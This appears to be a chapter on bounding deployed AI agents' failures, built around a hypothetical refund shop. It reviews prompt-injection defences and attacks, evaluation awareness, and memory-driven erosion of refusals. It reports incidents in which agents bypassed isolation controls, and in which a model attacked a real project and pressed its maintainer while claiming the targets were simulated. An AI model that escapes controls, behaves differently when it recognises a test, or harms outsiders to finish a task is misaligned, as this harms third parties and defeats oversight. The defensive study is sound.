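A refund desk does one job, so the shop can write its rules once. An office assistant does many. Sending an email is right when the user asks for one and suspicious when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that writes new rules for each task:

1. An AI model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules about which calls the agent may make and with what values. For example, the agent may send chat messages, but only to Alice.
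2. An ordinary program checks every call against the rules. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and the program blocks any call that no rule covers. The agent gets an explanation and can carry on with its task.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical formulas, works out whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they allow nothing new, they take effect at once. Otherwise they need approval.

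Progent doesn't let an agent's permissions grow without approval, even if hostile text fools the model that writes the permission rules. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. The approver in that experiment accepted every request, to represent a careless user, so the 1.0% mostly measures how well the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

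Adaptive attackers have had little success so far. Ma and colleagues built a six-round attacker that got past the classifier PIGuard. Against Progent, it succeeded in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o mini, slightly below the fixed attack's 8.2%, and in 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, above the fixed attack's 1.5%.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a separate test in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both drove the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the whole experiment three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to add it to the permitted calls. Task success here is the share of user tasks that the agent completed with an attack present. All figures are in per cent.

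| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Task success, no defence | Task success, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 |

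The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. The 2.6% is therefore weak evidence that the defence is strong. It comes from one hand-made attack on one weak model, and nobody tried a computer-optimised attack or one that used only permitted calls. The workspace setting doesn't help the comparison, because its attacks failed even with no defence. Excluding that setting, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

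The defence cut task success by about half in two of the three settings. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the rule-writing model runs again after tool calls. Larger models lose less task success on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo suits this kind of defence. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with more tools and longer sequences of steps. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on these new tasks with no attack present, GPT-4o mini's task success fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 36.7% to 1.7%.

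The shop can avoid most of this because its agent needs the same few tools every day. A person can write the rules, and no model has to revise them while processing a customer's message.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Progent lets the agent read hostile text but restricts what the agent can do. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps hostile text away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, the reader, handles untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, calls the tools and passes the reader's answers along as values that the planner never sees.

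Suppose the program reads a chat channel, asks the reader for Bob's email address and sends Bob a message about a meeting. A hostile message in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the planner wrote the steps before the program read the channel, but it could still make the reader return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call. A rule might block sending anything to an address from an untrusted source.

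In Ma and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attacker succeeded against CaMeL in at most 1.8% of cases on any of five models. But CaMeL reduced ordinary task success more than any other defence did on four of the five. GPT-4o mini's task success rate fell from 66.7% to 26.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 77.2% to 52.6%.

CaMeL reduces success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave industrial maintenance tasks to teams of agents, each running CaMeL, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off the rules about tags, so the loss came from the way CaMeL plans. Most failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data, and the need for another step appeared only later.

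How much usefulness an agent loses with this design therefore depends heavily on whether someone can plan the job in advance. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a favourable case, in which the plan did not depend on the contents of a web page. A small model with this design resisted every attack and kept 90% of its usefulness, although the 90% comes from only ten runs.

Refunds are close to the favourable case. The shop's program could get an order number and one reason from a fixed list from the reader, look up the price and date in the ledger, and either refund that price or open a ticket. A forged approval from a manager would have no effect, because the program doesn't use one. A customer could still falsely claim that a parcel arrived broken. CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding steps, but the text can still affect which of the planned steps the program takes.

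The protection can also break when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each using CaMeL, and asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated that request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a larger test with fixed attacks, 12.9% succeeded with no defence and 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. None succeeded when the agents sent instructions and data through separate channels. The refund shop would face the same problem if its agent forwarded customers' words to a second agent that issues store credit.

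CaMeL also checks its rules one call at a time. That works for "never pay twice" but not for "every order must end with a refund or a ticket", because no single call breaks the second rule. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the planner's whole program before it runs. Their system maps the program's possible paths, searches for one that breaks the rule, and returns that path to the planner for repair. The check covers only the plan, so an order can still end without a refund or a ticket if the ticket system is down.

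### A simple controller that takes over

The shop needs another program that can act after the agent fails. Control engineers have a standard design for this called *Simplex*, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine. When the machine's state approaches the edge of the safe range, a monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. *GURU* (2026) lists flight control and spacecraft among the uses of Simplex.

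The simple controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. It doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. The difference in how the two controllers work also helps, because copies of one design tend to share its faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes.

The shop's simple controller could be a program that blocks the agent's calls and opens a ticket for every unsettled order. The monitor could switch to it when the service refuses five payments in an hour, the ledger falls more than two minutes behind, or the day's refunds reach 90% of the cap. If a single order stays unsettled for an hour, the program could open a ticket without stopping the agent.

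The switch has to come early enough to keep the total under the cap, so the monitor should count money when the agent sends a payment request. If it counts money only when a payment is confirmed, 100 unanswered requests for $500 each can push the total $50,000 past the cap. The shop also has to accept that most customers will wait after a switch, because its clerks can't handle 10,000 requests a day.

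*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt such methods to language models as an open question, because these models fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. An aircraft's monitor can read speed and angle, but the shop's monitor can read only totals, refusals and the time, none of which shows that the agent has accepted a false claim. The simple controller therefore protects the shop from a runaway agent, but hardly at all from one that makes plausible mistakes at a normal pace.

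### Testing the limit itself

Once the shop relies on a limit, a fault in the limit can do as much damage as a fault in the agent. Ordinary tests find many such faults. The tester sends the payment service requests for $500.01, a negative amount and an amount in another currency, then cuts the service's connection to its records. Without that connection, the service has to refuse every payment. The tester should also send pairs of requests for the same order at the same time. If the service checks for an earlier refund and records the new one in two separate steps, both requests may pass the check before the service records either refund.

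The daily cap should run in a separate program so that one fault doesn't disable both limits. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) draws the same lesson from the Goldsboro bomb, on which only one of four safety mechanisms worked.

A limit also has no effect on actions that bypass it. Shi and colleagues offer a version of Progent that sits between an agent and its outside tools. It needs no change to the agent, but it can't control the agent's built-in tools. The shop should list every way the agent can give something away, including store credit, discount codes, replacement goods and a note asking a clerk to pay. Only the payment service should hold the bank password. Testers can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to move money without the service.

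Harm can also come from steps that the rules allow. Suppose the agent may update a customer's bank details and may refund an order. A hostile message could get it to replace the customer's bank details with a thief's and then send a legitimate refund there. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. If the agent has few tools, the shop can search systematically for harmful sequences of calls. With six tools there are 1,554 possible sequences of up to four calls, before counting the different values in each call, and a program can run them all against the test system. In this example, the shop can prevent the theft by adding a rule that refunds go only to the card that paid.

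The last test is whether the agent stops on command. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, a Homeland Security Newswire article, calls this a *stand-down drill*. Testers check that an agent told to stop is no longer doing anything and can no longer reach any system, because an agent that promises to stop can still act while its tools work. The article also recommends drills for agents that work as a team. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages.

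For the refund shop, a drill could run as follows:

1. Testers start 100 copies of the agent in the test system, all handling orders, and leave several refund calls unanswered.
2. A clerk gives the command to stop, and software cancels the agents' credentials at the same moment.
3. Testers use the old credentials to request a refund, which the payment service must refuse.
4. They wait an hour and check the service's log for late calls, including scheduled retries and calls from any other agent that the copies had started.
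5. They check that every open order has a ticket, and record how long after the command the service accepted its last new request.

The agent handles about seven requests a minute, so at $500 each, every minute of delay can cost about $3,500. A ten-minute delay can cost about $35,000. An agent stuck in a loop could process orders much faster, so the payment service also needs a cap on refunds per minute.

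## Testing agents that change or recognise a test

The shop's bound covers only the version of the refund agent that it tested. By next month, the shop may have switched to a newer model or added a tool, or the agent may have changed itself, for instance by saving notes on past customers. Even an unchanged agent may have recognised the test and taken more care than it does with real customers.

### Changes by the developer

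A change that looks trivial can still affect how an agent behaves. In airline tests by He, Dong and colleagues, removing one cue from the interface made agents much less likely to reread a reservation. The size of a change is therefore a worse guide to how much the shop must retest than the behaviour it could affect and the cost of each test.

Fault tests are cheap. Eleven cases with 537 clean runs each come to 5,907 runs, which 21 copies of the agent can finish in under five hours at a minute per run. The attack test takes up to 15,000 attempts and two people for a week. The shop might set these rules, which are invented like the rest of the example:

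| Change | Fault cases to repeat | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or a new version of the same model | All | Full |
| Reworded instructions | All | Automated attackers only |
| New wording in the refund tool's messages | All that call the refund tool | None |
| New tool, such as store credit | All, plus new cases from a fresh hazard analysis | Full |
| Longer wait before a retry | False report, no answer and the combined case, on both sides of the new setting | None |
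| New rule in the payment service | All that call the refund tool, because the agent will meet refusals it has not met before | None, but test the rule itself |

Where a row skips a test, the shop is assuming that the change can't affect the behaviour that test checks, and it should write down why. It should also ask its provider for a dated version of the model that stays fixed. If the provider can change the model under the same name, the shop needs a short daily test to detect unannounced changes.

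Regulators of medical devices had to deal with the cost of approving every change. Under the approach of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device that uses AI. The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and follows a version from December 2024. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe three things:

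- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) suggests this may particularly help devices designed to evolve.

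The shop could write a similar plan. The plan might let it reword the agent's instructions and set the wait before a retry anywhere between one and five minutes. After each change, the shop would repeat the tests in the table and restore the old version if the agent failed them or sent clerks twice as many tickets. In the impact assessment, it would note that a longer wait leaves more orders open when a clerk gives the command to stop. The plan would not cover a new tool or a higher cap on refunds.

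Such a plan works for changes somebody can describe beforehand. Notes an agent writes for itself are harder to include, because the shop would have to say in advance what the notes may contain and how it will check them.

### Agents that learn from harmless work

An agent can save notes on finished tasks and read them before starting new ones. It can also write small programs, usually called skills, for later use, or retrain its own model on its results. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that safety certification normally requires a correct and complete specification before a system starts work. That specification may be out of date by the end of the first day if the agent keeps learning.

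In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. The agent saved its past actions with the customers' ratings and read the relevant ones before answering the next customer. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

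That is one simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but gives little evidence of how often. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 deliberately misleading histories and placed them in the memory of agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 71.8% of cases on average, the agents repeated what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memory they never did. The figure therefore measures how easily a bad record sways an agent once one exists.

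Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals even when nothing in it is misleading. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent summarise its own strategies over three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Adding an instruction to treat the memories as references raised the rate to only 66.9%.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in seven models. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or moving objects around a simulated house, and the models did not change. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks, with up to three relevant notes at each step. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each of five models carried out.

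| Model | Browser tasks, before | Browser tasks, after | Household tasks, before | Household tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks), which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

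A longer prompt alone can change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks before learning, 51% with notes it gathered as it worked, and 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused the rise. The notes describe how to complete a task but not when to refuse one. Adding more notes made the agent less safe, and no model returned to its starting level of safety as it kept working.

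Adding records of refused requests to the memory limited the rise, but the agents then refused legitimate tasks more often. At the refund shop, this would leave clerks with more tickets to handle.

Agents that write their own tools have a related problem. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues asked agents to do a harmless job and then a similar one with a security trap. Across eight models, the agents created or reused a tool unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Models that retrained themselves lost their safety training gradually, whereas the refund agent changed within ten rounds. A shop that watches for a slow trend would catch only the gradual change. None of these experiments used the latest models, which may resist better.

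### The X-15

In 1967, aircraft engineers encountered a self-adjusting system in an abnormal state on the third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space. Control surfaces have to move further in the thin air at high altitude to have the same effect, so the plane's controller continually adjusted its *gain*, the strength of its response to an error.

On 15 November 1967, according to NASA's account, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and distracted the pilot, Michael Adams. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet (36 km), upside down and diving. The controller needed to reduce the gain as the air thickened, but an oscillation that had started as the spin ended prevented it from doing so. The aircraft pitched up and down more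 and more violently until it broke apart, killing Adams.

The accident board blamed the initial loss of control on distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo. The controller then prevented the aircraft from recovering. Even if the aircraft's 64 earlier flights all count as tests without failure, they support an upper bound no tighter than 4.6% on the chance of failure per flight, and none of them reproduced the controller's state as the aircraft left that spin.

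A case list for a system that adjusts itself therefore has to include the system's own settings. The shop's table has a case where the agent's notes list a refunded order as unpaid. If the agent learns, the shop also needs cases where the notes are accurate but the agent has learned the wrong lesson from them, for example that customers who get refunds give high ratings.

### Keeping a bound on an agent that learns

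The surest option is to freeze the agent and start every request with an empty memory. A person can still read the week's failures and add an instruction, which then goes through the same retests as any other change. The loss of memory matters little for a refund agent but much more for a coding assistant, which would forget the project between requests.

Other builders let the agent learn but require checks before it may use what it has learned. *SKILL.nb* (2026) accepts a change only after it passes offline checks by fixed rules, and can return to the earlier version if the agent gets worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing each new skill in isolation, moving it to a staging library, and having a person approve it for real use. *Skill-V* (2026) attaches a contract to each skill specifying the observable results it should produce, so that later experience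 can show whether the skill is wrong.

Gates have two weaknesses. First, each retry gives a bad skill another chance to pass. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) lets an agent patch a new skill that fails a check and try again, and describes passing as "not a guarantee of correctness". Second, a gate usually examines one change at a time. Each note in Zhao and colleagues' experiment would have passed as harmless, but the agents became less safe with all of them together. A shop therefore has to test the whole agent with its current notes, which amounts to a retest.

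The shop could also limit what the agent may change. *SafeEvolve* (2026) gives its updating model a template that permits edits to a bank of skills and forbids edits to the safety prompt, the tools and the checks. The shop should enforce a rule like this with file permissions, since a model may ignore an instruction. But the simulated refund agent went wrong through its memory alone, so the limit also has to cover what goes into the memory. Remembering ratings might cause a double refund, though remembering a customer's preferred language is unlikely to.

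An agent can change between scheduled tests. If it learns a bad lesson at nine in the morning and the shop tests at midnight, it handles about 6,250 requests in between. Short, frequent tests can reveal a sudden collapse sooner. An agent that fails 30% of its test requests has a 97% chance of failing at least one of ten, so ten runs an hour would usually catch it within the hour. Ten runs would almost never detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, so the shop still needs the long test at night. Every test should run on a copy of the agent's memory, so that the test orders don't end up in the original.

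Freezing is clearly best for the refund agent. A shop that needs an agent to learn should treat each night's memory as a new version, test it, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Even then, the bound applies only to the memory that was tested, and the agent starts adding to it the next morning.

### How often models notice a test

Freezing the agent doesn't help if it behaves differently when someone is testing it. *Test recognition*, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts mixed with 333 transcripts of real use, and asked them in several ways which were tests. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect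 recognition scores 1.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and at each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. Companies have released stronger models since. The score measures what a model can tell when asked, but a model at work may never consider the question.

What models write while working is also a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded the internal activity of six open models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activity to get a direction for each model, then measured how far its activity on new prompts lay along that direction. At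 each model's best layer, this measure separated tests from real conversations with a score above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of recognising a test. The measure barely predicted which answers would mention a test, and in four of the six models it did no better than a random direction.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise finds at least three weakly related traits: the signal inside the model, its ability to distinguish tests from real use, and how easily a rewritten prompt changes its classification. A single score for test recognition can hide differences among these traits.

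### Whether it changes what they do

Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' behaviour hardly changes when they say someone is testing them. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that inserting or deleting such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites a study in which strengthening or weakening models' recognition of a test shifted safety-relevant behaviour in different directions in different models. An average over models could therefore show no effect even if individual models changed a great deal.

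In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

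If that belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published a test of this:

1. They took the run up to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as agents on long tasks routinely do to save space.
2. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.
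3. They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, with another program inventing the tools' replies so that nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within scope and would harm anyone.

After about four added factual statements, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. An explicit ban worked much better than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

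Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. It gave bad arguments that its target was simulated, for example that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported this conclusion. Telling the shop's agent "these customers are real" is therefore a weak safeguard. Prohibiting the action is better, and blocking it in the payment service is better still.

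They then ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity scenarios in which an attack on an outsider would help.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
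| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither of the two zero results supports a bound on failures in real use. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might attack an easier target. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead be too high, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently with real ones.

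A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had connected the models to the internet. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's computer. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that when Anthropic later questioned the model, 79% of its answers described the computer as built for the exercise and 21% described it as real but part of the exercise.

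The shop should therefore count a wrongful refund in a test as a failure even if the agent wrote that the money wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues give evaluators much the same advice.

### What recognition does to a bound

A bound assumes that the test runs resemble real use, and recognition can break that assumption for every run at once. The damage depends on two shares. Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test, and *f* the share of real requests that it mistakes for a test. Suppose the worst, that the agent never fails when it suspects a test. All the failures then come from the other runs, a share of 1 − *r*. If the test gave a bound of *b*, the failure rate in those runs could be as high as *b* ÷ (1 − *r*). In real use, the agent is unsuspecting in a share 1 − *f* of requests, so its failure rate is at most

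*b* × (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

This holds when *r* is at least as large as *f* and recognition has nothing to do with how difficult the order is.

| Tests recognised (*r*) | Real requests mistaken for tests (*f*) | What a 1% bound becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | No bound |

An agent that is equally suspicious of being tested in tests and in deployment does not weaken the bound, because it behaves the same way in both. Such an agent is somewhat plausible. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, the models called them tests about half the time.

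More runs can make up for partial recognition, but no number of runs helps if the agent recognises every test. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real customers for tests, the shop needs about 3,000 clean runs instead of 299. To calculate this number, the shop has to know *r*, and it can't get *r* from the transcripts. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but identified the scenario as one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. If it never mistook real requests for tests, a 1% bound would become 1.02% at the first rate and 1.8% at the second.

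### Making the test look like work

The shop can disguise its tests more easily than AISI can. A cybersecurity challenge is recognisable as a test, but a refund test can look exactly like real refund work because the agent sees a customer's message, an order and a ledger in both. Careless details usually give a test away, such as round prices, a customer named Test, or a ledger with no other activity.

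The shop can check for this by giving its model a mixture of real and test transcripts and asking which are which, as Li and colleagues did. If the model can't beat guessing, *r* and *f* are probably close. Their experience suggests that the shop should try many wordings of the question, because wordings that work on one model can do badly on another. It also suggests that the replies in both sets of transcripts should come from the same model, because the writer's style affects the verdict.

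The most realistic test material is real traffic. The shop can replay yesterday's messages in its test system and add a false report to each refund. This works well for a customer who wrote once. In a longer conversation, the earlier replies come from the old model, and a new model may notice. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of such conversations with new ones written by the judging models, but the original writer's style still affected the verdicts about as much as before. If the shop replays only the customer's side, the customer's second message may no longer answer what the new agent said. The shop can avoid this by having another AI model play the customer after the first message, but then the customer is artificial again.

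*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A developer with access to a model's internals could run a safety test twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested. A higher failure rate in the second run would mean that the normal test had made the model look safer than it was.

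The method has been shown on a model built to have the problem, and real models may be messier. Heidari and colleagues could change how often four open models mentioned a test by steering them along their recognition signals, but strong adjustments sometimes broke the output, and one model returned empty replies. They also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned the possibility of a test too often for the results to be reliable.

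A shop that rents its model can't adjust the model's internals, but it can ask the developer whether the published failure rates held when the signal was suppressed. It can also keep its payment limits, which work whether or not the agent suspects a test.

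## Updating the cases as hazards change

The shop can freeze its refund agent, but it can't freeze the agent's surroundings. A case list that was right on the day of the test can become wrong without any change to the agent:

- *New tools.* The warehouse software starts adding notes to orders, and the agent reads them.
- *New uses.* The shop opens in a second country, and customers ask for refunds in a currency that no test included.
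- *Larger scale.* Sales grow to 100,000 requests a day. The bound of 1 double payment in 100 false reports still holds, but the average loss it allows rises from $50 to $500 a day.
- *Other agents.* Customers send AI agents of their own to argue for refunds, at any hour and as often as the shop will answer.
- *Events that nobody wrote down.* Either nobody thought of them, or somebody judged them too unlikely to list.

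### The wave at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a tsunami on its list, but a much smaller one than the tsunami that came. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company planned the plant in the 1960s, Japan had no guideline for setting a design height. TEPCO, as the company is known, took the highest wave in the historical records, about 3.1 m, and later raised the figure to 5.7 m. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of 14 to 15 m over the site. The American Nuclear Society gives the heights for four plants on that coast, in metres:

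| Plant | Design height | Estimated tsunami | Ground level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1–4 | 5.7 | 14–15 | 10 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 5–6 | 5.7 | 14–15 | 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 | 6.5–7 | 12 |
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 13.8 |
| Tokai Daini | 4.9 | 5.0–5.4 | 6.1–8.0 |

The tsunami exceeded the design height at three of the four plants: Fukushima Daiichi, Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini. At Fukushima Daini and Tokai Daini, the main buildings stood on ground high enough to stay above the water. At Fukushima Daiichi, the water rose above that ground, and it was the only plant where reactor cores melted.

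The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a detailed account of the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2015. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The seawalls, which the operator, TEPCO, had built for waves of up to 5.5 m, stopped the first wave. About ten minutes later, the second wave flooded the pumps that cooled most of the generators, then the generators and their electrical connections. Only one of the 13 generators kept running. Two others probably survived the water but couldn't supply power because their switchgear was in a flooded basement.

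Five of the six reactor units lost all AC power. The plant's batteries could cover such a loss for eight hours, but in three units the water had reached the batteries too, and the operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the water level in the reactors. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. The backups differed in design but stood in the same low places, so one event disabled nearly all of them.

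Nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's exposure to natural hazards during its lifetime, and no Japanese rule required it. Japanese scientists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake credible off that coast, although Chile, Alaska and Sumatra had all had earthquakes above magnitude 9 since 1960. TEPCO's trial calculations with a newer earthquake model had given flood levels close to those of 2011. The company was still evaluating these results when the tsunami struck, and had taken no extra precautions.

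### What the nuclear rules added

The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a 2024 safety guide (SSG-88), explains how designers of new plants should deal with events beyond the design basis.

*Design extension conditions* are accidents that are worse than the design-basis accidents, or that involve additional failures, and that nuclear plant designers must still plan for. A typical example is the loss of all alternating-current (AC) power. The standard of proof is lower because designers may use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones. More harm is also permitted. Nobody outside the plant should need protection after a design-basis accident, but people may need it after a design extension condition, as long as the protective measures are limited in time and area.

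The same approach works well for the shop, which left ledger errors off its list and can now add them under a weaker requirement. While the ledger is wrong, the agent may make mistakes on single orders, but the day's refunds must stay under the daily cap, and the shop must be able to work out afterwards from its bank statements who received what. The cap must then count the payments itself, because a cap that reads the ledger would fail along with it. In choosing such cases, though, the shop has less to guide it than a reactor designer, who can draw on failure data for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data for a language model.

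The IAEA also tells designers to assume that one external hazard may affect every reactor on a site. That advice applies even more strongly to agents, because a hundred copies of the refund agent share one model and one provider. Whatever makes one copy fail will probably make the rest fail at the same time.

*Practical elimination* applies to accidents whose consequences nobody could reasonably limit, such as a large release of radioactivity. The designer must show that the sequence of events is physically impossible or, failing that, show with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. A low calculated probability isn't enough without engineering analysis. A claim of physical impossibility may not rely on active components or operator actions. Some reactor cores meet that standard for a runaway rise in power, because their physics suppresses any increase.

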